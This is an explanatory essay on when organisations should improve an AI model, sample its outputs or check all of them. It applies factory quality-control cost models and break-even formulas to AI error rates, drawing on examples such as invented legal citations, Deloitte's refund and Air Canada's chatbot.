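# When to Reduce an AI Model's Errors and When to Check Its Outputs

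## The choice between a better model, a sample and a full check

Organisations use AI models to read invoices, write software, summarise contracts and look up legal citations, and the models sometimes make mistakes. To reduce errors, an organisation can pay for a more accurate model, pay people to check a sample of the work, or pay them to check all of it. Telephone manufacturers faced much the same choice in the 1920s over the parts they made, and their engineers developed methods for working out the cost of each option. Those methods apply to AI with some changes. Here, an output means one unit of AI work that can be right or wrong, such as one extracted invoice, one code change or one citation.

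The two extreme options are to use every output unchecked and to do the work by hand. Lijo (2026) compares them in a thought experiment in *Counting the Bandages*. An analyst takes 90 minutes to write a one-page brief by hand, using figures from three companies' filings. An analyst who starts from an AI draft, checks it against the filings and fixes two wrong figures takes 34 minutes. A colleague who reads the same draft and sends it without checking the figures takes six minutes, but both errors remain. Whether the colleague has saved any time depends on how much time the errors take from whoever finds them. People also make mistakes when they work by hand, so Lijo proposes a blind audit of finished work done with and without AI, to count only the extra errors that get through with AI.

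The cost of doing a task by hand limits what an organisation can sensibly spend on checking AI output. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who either does a task or hands it to AI. In the model, using AI includes the costs of running it, verifying its output, and redoing the task whenever verification finds an error. These costs can cancel most of the saving. In 2025, OpenAI announced GDPval, its test of AI on professional tasks, and described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the accompanying paper reports a speed-up of only 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures.

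Firms may face growing pressure to skip checking entirely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying the result, which pushes firms to deploy AI unverified. This is a prediction from an economic model, not a measurement of what firms do.

### Five quantities and an invoice example

The choice depends mostly on five quantities. The table gives an example value for each, based on an invented firm whose AI reads 10,000 supplier invoices a month and passes the amounts on for payment.

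| Quantity | Meaning | Invoice illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | Share of outputs that are wrong before any checking | 5%, or 500 invoices a month |
| Cost of a check (c) | What it costs to inspect one output once, in money or paid time | $2 |
| Detection rate (d) | Share of wrong outputs that a check catches | 80% |
| Loss from an escaped error (L) | Average total cost of one escaped error | $102 |
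| Repair cost (r) | What it costs to correct an error that a check has caught | $2 |

An escaped error is a wrong output that goes into use because nobody caught it. Some errors escape even when a clerk checks every invoice. At a detection rate of 80%, the clerk catches 400 of the 500 wrong invoices and misses 100. A clerk can also mark a correct invoice as wrong, which is a false alarm, but the illustration assumes that this never happens.

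L is an average, so a few large overpayments among many harmless errors can produce the same $102 as a steady run of medium-sized ones. It depends far more on how the firm uses the output than on the model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues against choosing models by benchmark score because a credit-decision system and an internal search assistant can run on the same model and tolerate very different failure rates. Some losses are also hard to price. *RADE* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems by their full cost, adds up running costs, review, retries and the expected cost of ordinary failures, but sets a limit on severe harm that the system must stay within. A dangerous clinical suggestion may have no price, unlike a wrong invoice amount, and for such outputs the inspection calculation can only rank the options that stay within the limit.

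### From inspection departments to quality costs

Early factories relied on the skill of their workers and an occasional audit. As products grew more complicated, managers set up inspection departments to stop defective goods from reaching customers (Kolb and Hoover, *The History of Quality in Industry*, 2012). Walter Shewhart brought statistics into the work at Bell Telephone Laboratories with a memorandum issued on 16 May 1924 (NIST, *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*). His superior had wanted a better form of inspection report, and Shewhart proposed a chart for judging whether changes in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant (memorandum reprinted in John Hunter, *The First Control Chart*). A control chart plots the defect rate over time between two limits. Movement inside the limits is ordinary chance variation, so inspectors look for a cause when a point falls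 outside them.

In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Shewhart's colleagues Harold Dodge and Harry Romig set out to protect the buyer at the lowest inspection expense. Their sampling plans fix how many items to draw from a batch and how many defects to allow before someone must inspect the rest. The practice spread during the Second World War because testing every bullet was impractical and some tests destroyed the bullet. The training site CQE Academy describes wartime sampling as the compromise between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything.

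Accounting for the costs of poor quality came later. Joseph Juran, who had joined the Bell System as an engineer in 1924, published the *Quality Control Handbook* in 1951. A book extract from Simon & Schuster reports that Juran called the avoidable costs of poor quality "gold in the mine", which included scrap, repairs, extra inspection, complaints and lost goodwill. Armand Feigenbaum, who managed quality control at General Electric, sorted such costs into four classes. *A. V. Feigenbaum*, a profile by the American quality society ASQ, credits him with the first text to do so.

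ASQ's *Cost of Quality (COQ)* defines the classes of cost. Prevention costs are the costs of avoiding errors. Appraisal costs, here called inspection costs, are the costs of measuring and checking. Internal failure costs come from errors that the firm finds before the customer receives the product, and external failure costs come from errors found afterwards. The next table sorts the main AI expenses into these classes and shows the invented invoice firm's monthly bill under two of its options.

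| Class | AI expenses | No checks | Every invoice checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | A better model, clearer instructions, cleaner inputs | $0 | $0 |
| Inspection | Human review, automated checkers, trials of a model before purchase | $0 | $20,000 |
| Errors found inside the firm | Rework | $0 | $800 |
| Errors found by customers | Compensation, refunds, complaints, late corrections | $51,000 | $10,200 |

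With these figures, the full check costs $31,000 in total and no checking costs $51,000. A lower error rate or a more expensive check could make no checking the cheaper option. A better model would add a cost in the top row and reduce every failure cost below it.

ASQ describes prevention costs as money that a firm plans and spends before operation begins. But a better model usually costs more for every output, so the expense behaves like a running cost even though its purpose is prevention. The word "customer" also has to include the invoice firm's own payments department, which uses the output. Dodge and Romig's *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) uses "consumer" to mean whoever receives the product after inspection, which can be the next department in the same plant.

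*A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices* (Schiffauerova and Thomson, 2006) found that most quality programmes do not track quality costs, and that those that do mostly use this fourfold scheme or a similar one. ASQ cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of respondents felt that they fully understood how quality costs affect their finances. A firm that has never estimated the cost of its escaped errors will tend to think a better model and reviewers are too expensive, because it sees what they cost but not what they save.

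W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who taught quality control to American wartime engineers and later to Japanese managers, thought industry spent far too much on inspection and too little on prevention. The third of his fourteen points for managers, as listed in Hunter's *Deming's 14 Points for Management*, begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." A part's quality is already fixed by the time an inspector sees it. Hunter's *Inspection is too late* notes that Deming credited this idea to Dodge, the co-inventor of sampling plans, and adds that inspection is still useful as a source of data about the process. Deming also accepted full inspection in some cases, and *Out of the Crisis*, the book that contains the fourteen points, gives a break-even rule for when it is worth the cost.

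Deming's advice reasonably applies to office work such as reading invoices. Kolb and Hoover record that his sampling programme for the 1940 US census showed that statistical control suits clerical operations as well as factories. But Deming addressed managers who owned the process that made the parts. A firm that rents a model can rewrite its instructions, clean up its scans or switch to another vendor. It can seldom repair the model itself, so it largely has to buy prevention at the market price. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that this price climbs steeply at high accuracy, which bears on the old dispute over whether zero defects is ever the cheapest target.

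### Where AI outputs differ from factory parts

Dodge and Romig assumed that an inspector never overlooks a defect. That is acceptable for a lamp that must reach a minimum brightness, because a meter can measure it. But a wrong AI output can look exactly like a right one. A misread invoice total, for example, can be a plausible number in the correct field, and the error shows only when someone compares it with the original document. According to *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, the first minutes of checking catch conspicuous errors, but catching the rest takes recomputation, outside sources or an expert. The detection rate therefore depends on how much the firm is willing to pay per check.

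The choice also depends on how far the checker trusts the model. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was falsely told that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, up from none. The reviewer was a single AI model working under explicit costs, so the result does not carry over directly to people. Lijo cites a study of consultants that fits the pattern. On a task chosen to be just beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who had the AI worked faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. But Lijo concedes that they may simply have had little reason to check carefully in an experiment.

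A confidence score, a number attached to an output to show how likely it is to be right, does not always reveal plausible errors. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested how well four models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on six kinds of financial document work, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average for summaries of real filings was 0.52.

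Errors also cluster by type of input. In Ahuja's tests the models copied fixed fields out of fund documents without error, but their accuracy at reconciling balances across documents was about 80%. One of the four models scored 93% overall and 32% on reconciliation. The study is small, and its extraction and reconciliation documents were synthetic and cleaner than real paperwork, so the perfect score for copying fields may not hold for poor scans. The invoice firm's 5% error rate is an assumption about messier documents. The difference in accuracy between tasks matters more here than the exact scores. Suppose that 1,000 of the firm's 10,000 invoices are poor scans, that half of these come out wrong and that all the others are right. The error rate is still 5%, but $18,000 of the $20,000 spent on a full check goes on the 9,000 good scans, where there are no errors to find. Dodge and Romig,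 writing about factory inspection, advised against mixing batches made from different materials or under different conditions. Invoices arrive already mixed, so someone has to work out which differences between them affect the error rate.

Finally, the supplier can change the model suddenly. The Bell tables minimise inspection for what Dodge and Romig called uniform product, in which the probability of a defect stays constant. A process is stable if its errors occur independently and at a constant rate, and it drifts if that rate changes over time. A factory can drift too, as tools wear and materials vary, but its managers usually know when they have replaced a machine. A customer who uses a model over the internet may get a new version without doing anything. How often this changes error rates, and by how much, is poorly documented. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists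 "prompt-drift expenses" among the costs of renting a vendor's model but gives no figure for them, and Ahuja names stable behaviour across model versions as a requirement for regulated firms but does not test it.

If an update raised the error rate from 5% to 8%, the invoice firm would have 300 more wrong invoices a month. If the firm checked nothing, these would cost it another $30,600, and it would probably first hear of the change from its suppliers.

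## The error rate above which checking every output pays

The AI gets 5% of the invoice firm's 10,000 invoices wrong, so checking all of them saves the firm $20,000 a month. If the AI made far fewer errors, checking them all would cost more than it saved. The firm can calculate the break-even error rate, which is below 5%, from the five quantities in the illustration.

### Deriving the break-even rate

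An output that nobody checks is wrong with probability p and then causes the loss L. Its average cost is:

pL

A checked output costs c whether or not it is wrong. If it is wrong, the checker catches the error with probability d and the firm pays r to repair it. Otherwise the error escapes and the firm bears the whole loss. The average cost is:

c + p(dr + (1 − d)L)

Subtracting the second cost from the first leaves pd(L − r) − c, the average saving from one check. A check catches an error with probability pd, and each catch replaces a loss of L with a repair of r. Checking every output is therefore cheaper than checking none when:

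p > c / (d(L − r))

For the invoice firm, the threshold is $2 / (0.8 × $100), or 2.5%. The table shows the average cost per invoice at several error rates.

| Error rate | No checks | Every invoice checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.02 | $2.22 |
| 2.5% | $2.55 | $2.55 |
| 5% | $5.10 | $3.10 |
| 8% | $8.16 | $3.76 |

Making the wrong choice about whether to check outputs costs little when the error rate is close to the threshold. At an error rate of 3%, a firm that checks no invoices is only 40 cents per invoice worse off than if it checked them all.

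The break-even error rate depends as much on the detection rate as on the price of the check, so a firm that guesses its detection rate can only guess its break-even rate. Halving the price to $1 would lower the break-even rate to 1.25%. If the clerk caught only 40% of the wrong invoices, it would rise to 5%, and checking every invoice would save nothing.

The loss L is usually harder to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the factory version of the rule "logically unimpeachable" but objects that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess, since most of it is damage to the company's reputation. The invoice firm can partly avoid this problem by solving the formula for L. At a known error rate, checking pays when L is greater than r + c / (pd), which is $52 for this firm. Its managers can then judge whether an average escaped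 error costs more than $52 without estimating its exact cost.

The formula also assumes that a check has a fixed length and detection rate, although a checker can choose how long to spend. Lijo models this choice with a formula from search theory. If an output contains an error, a person who checks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. Checking is worth starting only if p is above κ / (L − r), where the loss L and the repair r are also measured in minutes. This is the break-even formula with κ in place of c/d.

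In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and causes a loss of ten hours if it escapes, so the threshold is about 0.85%. Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ (here five minutes) multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error rate p to the threshold. At an error rate of 2%, the best checking time is about four minutes, which catches 58% of the errors. At 5%, it is about nine minutes, which catches 83%. Checkers should spend longer on a worse model's outputs, but the best checking time rises slowly with the error rate.

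### Deming's rule for factory parts

Deming's rule in *Out of the Crisis* is the same formula, applied to a check that catches every error. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule for a factory that buys parts and builds them into a product. It costs k1 to inspect one part. If a defective part gets into the product, it costs k2 to take the product apart, repair it, reassemble it and test it again. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above k1/k2, and none if it is below.

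The factory also pays k to find a replacement for each defective part, whether it discovers the defect before or after assembly. In the notation used for AI outputs, the repair cost r is k and the loss L is k2 + k, so L − r is k2. When d is 1, the break-even rate is k1/k2. If the invoice firm's clerk caught every error, the firm's threshold would be 2% instead of 2.5%.

Deming's first example is a company that makes television sets. Testing an integrated circuit cost $0.30, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the threshold was 0.01. Only 0.00015 of the circuits were defective, or about one in 6,700. The company tested all of them, so it spent about $2,000 on tests for every $30 repair it avoided. SPC for Excel puts the waste at $0.296 per circuit, or $17.76 for a set with 60 circuits.

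The second example is a department store where transactions pass from one area to another. Inspecting a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost an average of $500, which gives a threshold of 0.0005. The error rate was 0.001, twice the threshold, so the store should have inspected every transaction. For each 1,000 transactions, it would spend $250 and avoid one $500 correction. An AI model that was right 99.9% of the time would still need every output checked at these prices.

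Deming's rule rests on four assumptions. It deals with a single part, and the factory has a supply of good parts to replace defective ones. The factory tests the final product before it leaves. A defective part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does. Because of the final test, a bad circuit costs at most a repair inside the factory. AI outputs often go into use without such a test. The invoice firm may hear about an overpayment months later or never, so its L has to include losses outside the firm.

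In 1985, Emmanuel Papadakis, who supervised quality systems and inspection technology at a manufacturer, applied the rule to several factory cases. The factories' practice matched the rule, and full inspection saved money or avoided costs where the rule called for it. Deming wanted factories to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything, but several of these factories did not reach that point over a long period and needed full inspection indefinitely. Although a few selected cases cannot show how often companies choose wrongly, these show that full inspection can be permanent. The same may be true of checking outputs at a firm that cannot repair the AI model it rents.

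Papadakis adds that the rule assumes continuous monitoring with control charts and does not apply to batches made while the process was out of control. SPC for Excel similarly warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Deming also recommended inspecting safety-critical parts. To gather data, he recommended testing new or changed parts for six months, and these arguably include new model versions.

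### Why the cheapest policy is all or none

As long as the figures in the illustration hold, checking half the invoices is never the best choice for the invoice firm. Checking a random half costs an average of $4.10 per invoice, halfway between $5.10 with no checks and $3.10 with a full check. Each extra check saves an average of $2, however many the clerk has already done, so the firm should check every invoice. At an error rate of 1%, each extra check loses an average of $1.20, so the firm should check none.

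The argument assumes that the process is stable, meaning that its outputs are independent and identically distributed, and that the total cost is the sum of separate costs for each output. Under these conditions, the cheapest policy is to check every output or none, even if the checkers make mistakes, provided that their mistakes are also independent. The result also covers plans that inspect a sample before deciding what to do with the rest of the batch, because if the error rate is known and errors are independent, the sample gives no information about the uninspected outputs.

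The first kind of exception arises when checks don't all cost the same. Suppose the invoice firm's clerks can check 4,000 invoices a month at $2 each, and any further checks need overtime at $5 each. At a 5% error rate, a check avoids an average of $4 in losses, so the firm should check 4,000 invoices and stop. The second kind arises when errors are not independent, so checking one output gives information about others. If one misread invoice suggests that others from the same supplier are wrong, checking a sample can show the clerks where to look next.

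*The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* reaches a similar result for production in several stages, with an optional inspection after each. Under certain conditions, the best plan at each stage is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it. An AI system that extracts an invoice, matches it to an order and schedules the payment has the same structure. Its owner has to decide at each step whether to check every output or none, and a fairly simple calculation finds the best combination.

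Lijo's small experiment tested how an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, behaves near a threshold. The reviewer could look up each of the nine figures in a brief. Each lookup was said to take three minutes, and an escaped error meant a loss of ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. When the reviewer was correctly told that the error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four briefs. At 5% it checked every figure in 54% of the briefs, and from 10% upwards it always did. In 96% of its reviews, it looked up either none of the figures or all nine.

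Within a single brief, however, Lijo estimated that looking up one figure would have taken less time overall than checking every figure or none, saving less than a minute per brief at an error rate of 2% and about four minutes at 5%. One lookup caught about a third of the planted errors because the reviewer tended to pick suspicious figures first. The all-or-none result applies to outputs that look equally risky, whereas some figures within a brief looked riskier than others.

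### How false alarms raise the threshold

The illustration has so far left out false alarms. Let f be the share of correct outputs that a checker marks as wrong, and a the cost of each false alarm. A full check then costs an extra (1 − p)fa per output, and it pays when:

p > (c + fa) / (d(L − r) + fa)

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the clerk does next. The clerk might hold the payment and ask the supplier to confirm the amount, which costs perhaps $20 in staff time. Worse, the clerk might replace a correct amount with a wrong one. The firm then pays $2 for the unnecessary repair and $102 for the new error, or $104 in all. The table gives the break-even error rate for the invoice illustration in both cases.

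| Correct invoices marked as wrong | $20 per false alarm | $104 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 8.5% |

Even a 2% false alarm rate produces 190 false alarms a month, because it applies to the 9,500 correct invoices. If each one introduces a new error, they cost $19,760 and cancel almost all of the $20,000 that the full check had saved. At a 5% false alarm rate, the clerk raises 475 false alarms and catches only 400 of the 500 real errors. The ratio of false alarms to caught errors rises as the model improves, since there are more correct invoices to flag by mistake and fewer wrong ones to find.

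Stricter checking can therefore cost more than it saves. Suppose the clerk catches 80% of wrong invoices and wrongly queries 1% of correct ones, at $20 per query. A stricter clerk catches 90% but wrongly queries 5% of correct ones. The stricter clerk finds 50 more wrong invoices a month, which saves $5,000, but makes 380 more unnecessary queries, which cost $7,600. Factories have the same problem, because measurement error leads inspectors to reject good items and ship bad ones (Wheeler, 2021, *Tightened 100-Percent Inspection*). A factory can respond by rejecting items that only just pass, but Wheeler finds that this is often prohibitively expensive.

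### When doing the work by hand is cheaper

At a high enough error rate, a firm should stop using the AI for the task. Suppose a clerk can enter an invoice by hand for $6 and gets 1% of them wrong. With a loss of $102 per escaped error, manual entry costs $7.02 per invoice. Checking all of the AI's work costs $2 per invoice plus $22 times the error rate, which reaches $7.02 at an error rate of about 23%. Ignoring the model's price, the firm should use the invoices unchecked below 2.5%, check them all between 2.5% and 23%, and enter them by hand above 23%.

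The range of error rates in which checking every output is best shrinks as checking becomes more expensive. If a check cost $5, nearly as much as manual entry, the range would run only from 6.25% to about 9%. At $6 it would disappear. Ahuja makes the same point about financial documents, where a tool is worth using even with a full review if checking is much cheaper than producing the answer, as with copying fields from a form, but not if checking costs nearly as much as working the answer out.

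Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, made this comparison for longer professional tasks. They used 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drawing up a legal or financial document. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes per task by their estimate, which cost $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. In the basic calculation, the expert reviews every attempt and does the task from scratch if the attempt is not good enough. The expected time is:

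M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's time, R is the review time and H is the time needed to do the work by hand. The acceptance rate w is the share of attempts that graders preferred to an expert's own work. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 39%. With 109 minutes of review and an average of 246 minutes of redoing work by hand, the total was 360 minutes, so the expert worked 1.12 times as fast as without AI. The same calculation in money gives a total of $307, including less than $1 for the model. The work would have cost 1.18 times as much without AI.

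By this formula, AI saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, which is about 28% at GPT-5's speed. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a w below this level and slowed the experts down. The first four rows of the next table come from Patwardhan and colleagues. The last two use their formula with newer acceptance rates.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Speed compared with an unaided expert | Times cheaper than an unaided expert |
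|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | about 1.5 | about 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | about 2.0 | about 2.5 |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (December 2025) reports that the model matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, working more than 11 times as fast at less than 1% of the cost. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives 38.8% for GPT-5 on the same measure, close to the 39% in the original calculation. The rate for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The two new rows assume that the task and the review still take experts as long as they did in 2025, and that both models work 11 times as fast as an expert at 1% of the cost.

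Comparable rates are missing for the newest models. The July 2026 launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) and the November 2026 leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* give Elo ratings instead, which rank models against each other. An Elo rating does not measure how often an expert would accept the work, so it cannot replace w in the formula.

Experts can also ask the model to try again before doing the task themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that, with unlimited attempts, an expert using GPT-5 is 1.39 times as fast as one working unaided, while an expert using GPT-4o is 0.46 times as fast. They think this underestimates the models' benefit, since people improve their instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. But the formula also gives every attempt the same chance of success, and a model that has failed a task once may well fail it again.

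The largest uncertainty is how much work a failed attempt causes. The formula counts an attempt as a failure whenever graders preferred the expert's version, even if the attempt was usable. When other experts examined a sample of GPT-5's failures, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated roughly 29% as bad or catastrophic (about 3% as catastrophic). If the expert redid only those, about 18% of all attempts, GPT-5 would make the work about 2.2 times as fast instead of 1.12 times.

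Experts can often reuse part of a failed attempt, too. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* adds a factor for the share of the task that a worker has to redo, and finds that lowering it from 100% to 80% barely changes the predicted quality of the work. Redoing less has more effect on time in the GDPval calculation, where GPT-5's speed-up would rise to 1.7 if experts redid half of each failed task. Lijo allows the repair to take anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, which puts the speed-up between 1.12 and 3.56. Even a perfect, instant model could not exceed a speed-up of 3.7 in this workflow, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on each review.

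Patwardhan and colleagues note that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, the chance that the expert's own work is poor and the time supervisors spend reviewing it. The first omission makes AI look better, and the other two make working by hand look better. Lijo adds that the calculation assumes a perfect review. Lijo compares workflows that differ in both time and errors by dividing the time AI saves by the number of extra errors it lets through. In the study of consultants working on a task just beyond the AI's abilities, AI saved about 48 minutes per extra wrong answer. Using it on that task therefore saved time overall only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than 48 minutes.

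As models improve, reviewing work replaces redoing it as the largest part of the cost. For GPT-5, review is 28% of the $307 total. With GPT-5.5's acceptance rate, it is about 60% of $144, so an organisation has more reason to ask whether it needs the review. If c is $86, r is $361, p is 15.1% and the review misses nothing, the break-even formula implies that reviewing every attempt pays only when using an unsatisfactory one would cost more than about $930 on average. If reviewers caught 80% of the unsatisfactory attempts, the threshold would be about $1,070. A slightly clumsy slide deck is unlikely to cost that much, but a wrong diagnosis could cost far more.

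## What an escaped error costs and who pays

An organisation can estimate the loss L by listing the possible outcomes of an escaped error. It multiplies the share of escaped errors it expects to end in each outcome by the estimated cost of that outcome, then adds up the results. The table shows this calculation for the invoice firm, using invented figures that give its loss of $102.

| What happens after the error escapes | Share of escaped errors | Cost each | Contribution to L |
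|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices within weeks and corrects the records | 70% | $20 | $14 |
| The firm and the supplier spend hours settling a dispute | 25% | $120 | $30 |
| The wrong amount reaches the annual accounts, which an accountant has to correct | 4% | $950 | $38 |
| An underpaid supplier holds back a delivery | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |

The two rarest endings account for only 5% of the errors but more than half of L. A firm can estimate the common endings by following about 50 old errors to their conclusion and recording the time and money each one took.

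Direct repair is the easiest cost to find. It usually exceeds r, the repair cost of a caught error, because someone also has to undo whatever others did with the wrong output. Compensation and legal penalties leave records too. Lost customers are harder to count, but a firm can multiply the profit it makes from a customer by the chance that an error drives the customer away. If one wrong answer in 200 loses a customer worth $2,000 in profit, L rises by $10. Some damage also grows until someone discovers the error, as when a firm sets its prices using a misread cost and loses money on every sale.

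### Court sanctions for invented citations

Courts publish their orders, so lawyers' mistakes with AI are unusually well documented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions involving material that AI invented, typically citations of cases that do not exist. On 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. There were 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by that date.

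Most of these decisions cost the offender no money. Vaquill found a sum of money in 158 of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Langham (2026), whose figures include people who represent themselves, counted 1,192 American cases from the start of 2025 to July 2026, and courts imposed monetary sanctions in 155 (13%).

The largest sum, $110,204.38, came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery in which three briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), the judge fined the lead lawyer $500 for each case and $1,000 for each quotation, a total of $15,500. The judge split the other $94,704.38, which covered the opposing side's legal fees, between the lead lawyer and a local colleague.

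The client may have lost far more than the lawyers. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that she had sought $12 million and that the judge permanently dismissed her claims. If she had a 10% chance of winning that amount, the dismissal cost her an expected $1.2 million, about 11 times what the lawyers had to pay. However, the judge found that she shared the blame, because she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself.

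The judge added the legal fees because a lawyer who knows the price of a fake citation might decide that it is worth paying. The break-even formula supports this reasoning. Suppose that checking a citation takes $25 of a lawyer's time and catches every fake, and that repairs cost nothing. If every fake led to a $500 fine, checking would save money at error rates above 5%. If courts noticed only one fake in ten, the expected fine would be $50 and the threshold would be 50%. The full $110,204.38 comes to about $4,800 for each invented case or quotation, which puts the threshold at about 0.5% if courts notice every fake and about 5% if they notice one in ten.

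Nobody knows what share of fake citations courts notice. Vaquill points out that the database can't be used to calculate a rate, because some AI-assisted filings with errors were never challenged. The sanctions therefore show only what a fake citation costs when a court notices it, which is one of the outcomes that make up L.

The cost also depends on what the lawyer does after the error is discovered. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes another Oregon case, in which a law firm filed two invented citations but avoided sanctions by promptly admitting it and taking steps that satisfied the court. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and barred them from practising before it for six months, attributing the severity to their repeated lack of candour. For a lawyer with many cases in that court, the suspension could easily cost more than the fine. Vaquill's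 *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) lists 19 American cases, and in 13 of them the court responded with something other than a financial penalty, such as suspending a lawyer or removing one from the case.

### Deloitte's refund and Air Canada's chatbot

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, part of the welfare system. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. According to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a journalist passed on an academic's complaint seven weeks later that the report cited books and an article that did not exist. The letters also show that Deloitte acknowledged using generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and said these tools had probably contributed to the errors.

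The department demanded the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded it and that the contract was worth about A$440,000, so the refund was about 22% of the fee. The refund does not measure the harm the errors did, because it was just the last instalment, and the department also based its demand on Deloitte's admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI.

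Besides paying the refund, Deloitte had its chief risk officer direct a review of both documents it had delivered, then corrected and reissued them. The findings and recommendations in them stayed the same. The department's staff spent weeks on the matter, and its deputy secretary wrote that the errors created "reputational risk for both the department and Deloitte". If the affair later cost Deloitte one contract of the same size, the lost revenue would be more than four times the refund.

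*Moffatt v. Air Canada* involved a much smaller sum. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline refused applications made after travel. A Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees (Rivers, 2024).

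The airline's staff also exchanged emails with Moffatt over several months, and an employee represented it before the tribunal. If this work took 20 hours at C$40 an hour, it cost almost as much as the award. In February 2023, three months after the conversation, the airline told Moffatt it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Any other passengers who received the same answer in the meantime would have increased the damage.

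### How rare large losses change the threshold

Ordinary errors at the invoice firm cost $102 on average. Suppose one escaped error in 10,000 also leads an underpaid supplier to withhold a critical part, which stops the firm's factory for days and costs it $1 million. The firm may never experience such a disaster, but the risk adds $100 to L, about as much as all the ordinary errors contribute. L rises to about $202, and the break-even error rate falls from 2.5% to 1.25%.

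A short record without disasters is weak evidence about this part of L. If the firm checks nothing, 500 errors escape each month, or 6,000 a year, and the chance of a year without the disaster is 55%. If it checks every invoice, 1,200 errors escape a year and the chance is 89%. In both cases the firm is more likely than not to avoid the disaster that year, even though the danger is real.

To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 escaped errors causes a disaster, the firm would need to see about 30,000 escaped errors without a disaster. This would take five years with no checks and 25 years with a full check, and the firm would probably have changed its model several times by then. The record also looks better than it should because recent errors may not have caused their losses yet.

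The firm therefore has to estimate the worst losses from other evidence, such as near misses and other firms' cases. It can also ask how large a payment the AI can trigger and what would happen if the amount were wrong. A rough estimate is often enough. If the disaster followed one escaped error in 100,000, it would add $10 to L and the threshold would be about 2.3%. Because the firm's AI has a 5% error rate, the firm should check every invoice under either estimate. The choice of estimate would matter for a model with an error rate between the two thresholds, such as 2%.

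Limiting the worst loss may also be cheaper than checking everything. The invoice firm could confirm payments with the few suppliers whose parts the factory cannot do without. If this prevented the disaster, L would return to $102.

### Losses that fall on other people

So far the invoice firm has paid for all the damage its errors cause. Suppose instead that its suppliers bear half of the damage, in staff time and disrupted work. The firm now loses $51 when an error escapes, but it still pays the full $2 for each check and $2 for each repair. Its own threshold is $2 / (0.8 × $49), or 5.1%.

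| Share of L that the firm pays | Error rate above which the firm gains by checking |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 10.6% |

At an error rate of 5%, a firm that pays half of the loss will skip the checks because this saves it $400 a month. Skipping them costs its suppliers $20,400 a month, so the firm and its suppliers together lose $20,000 a month.

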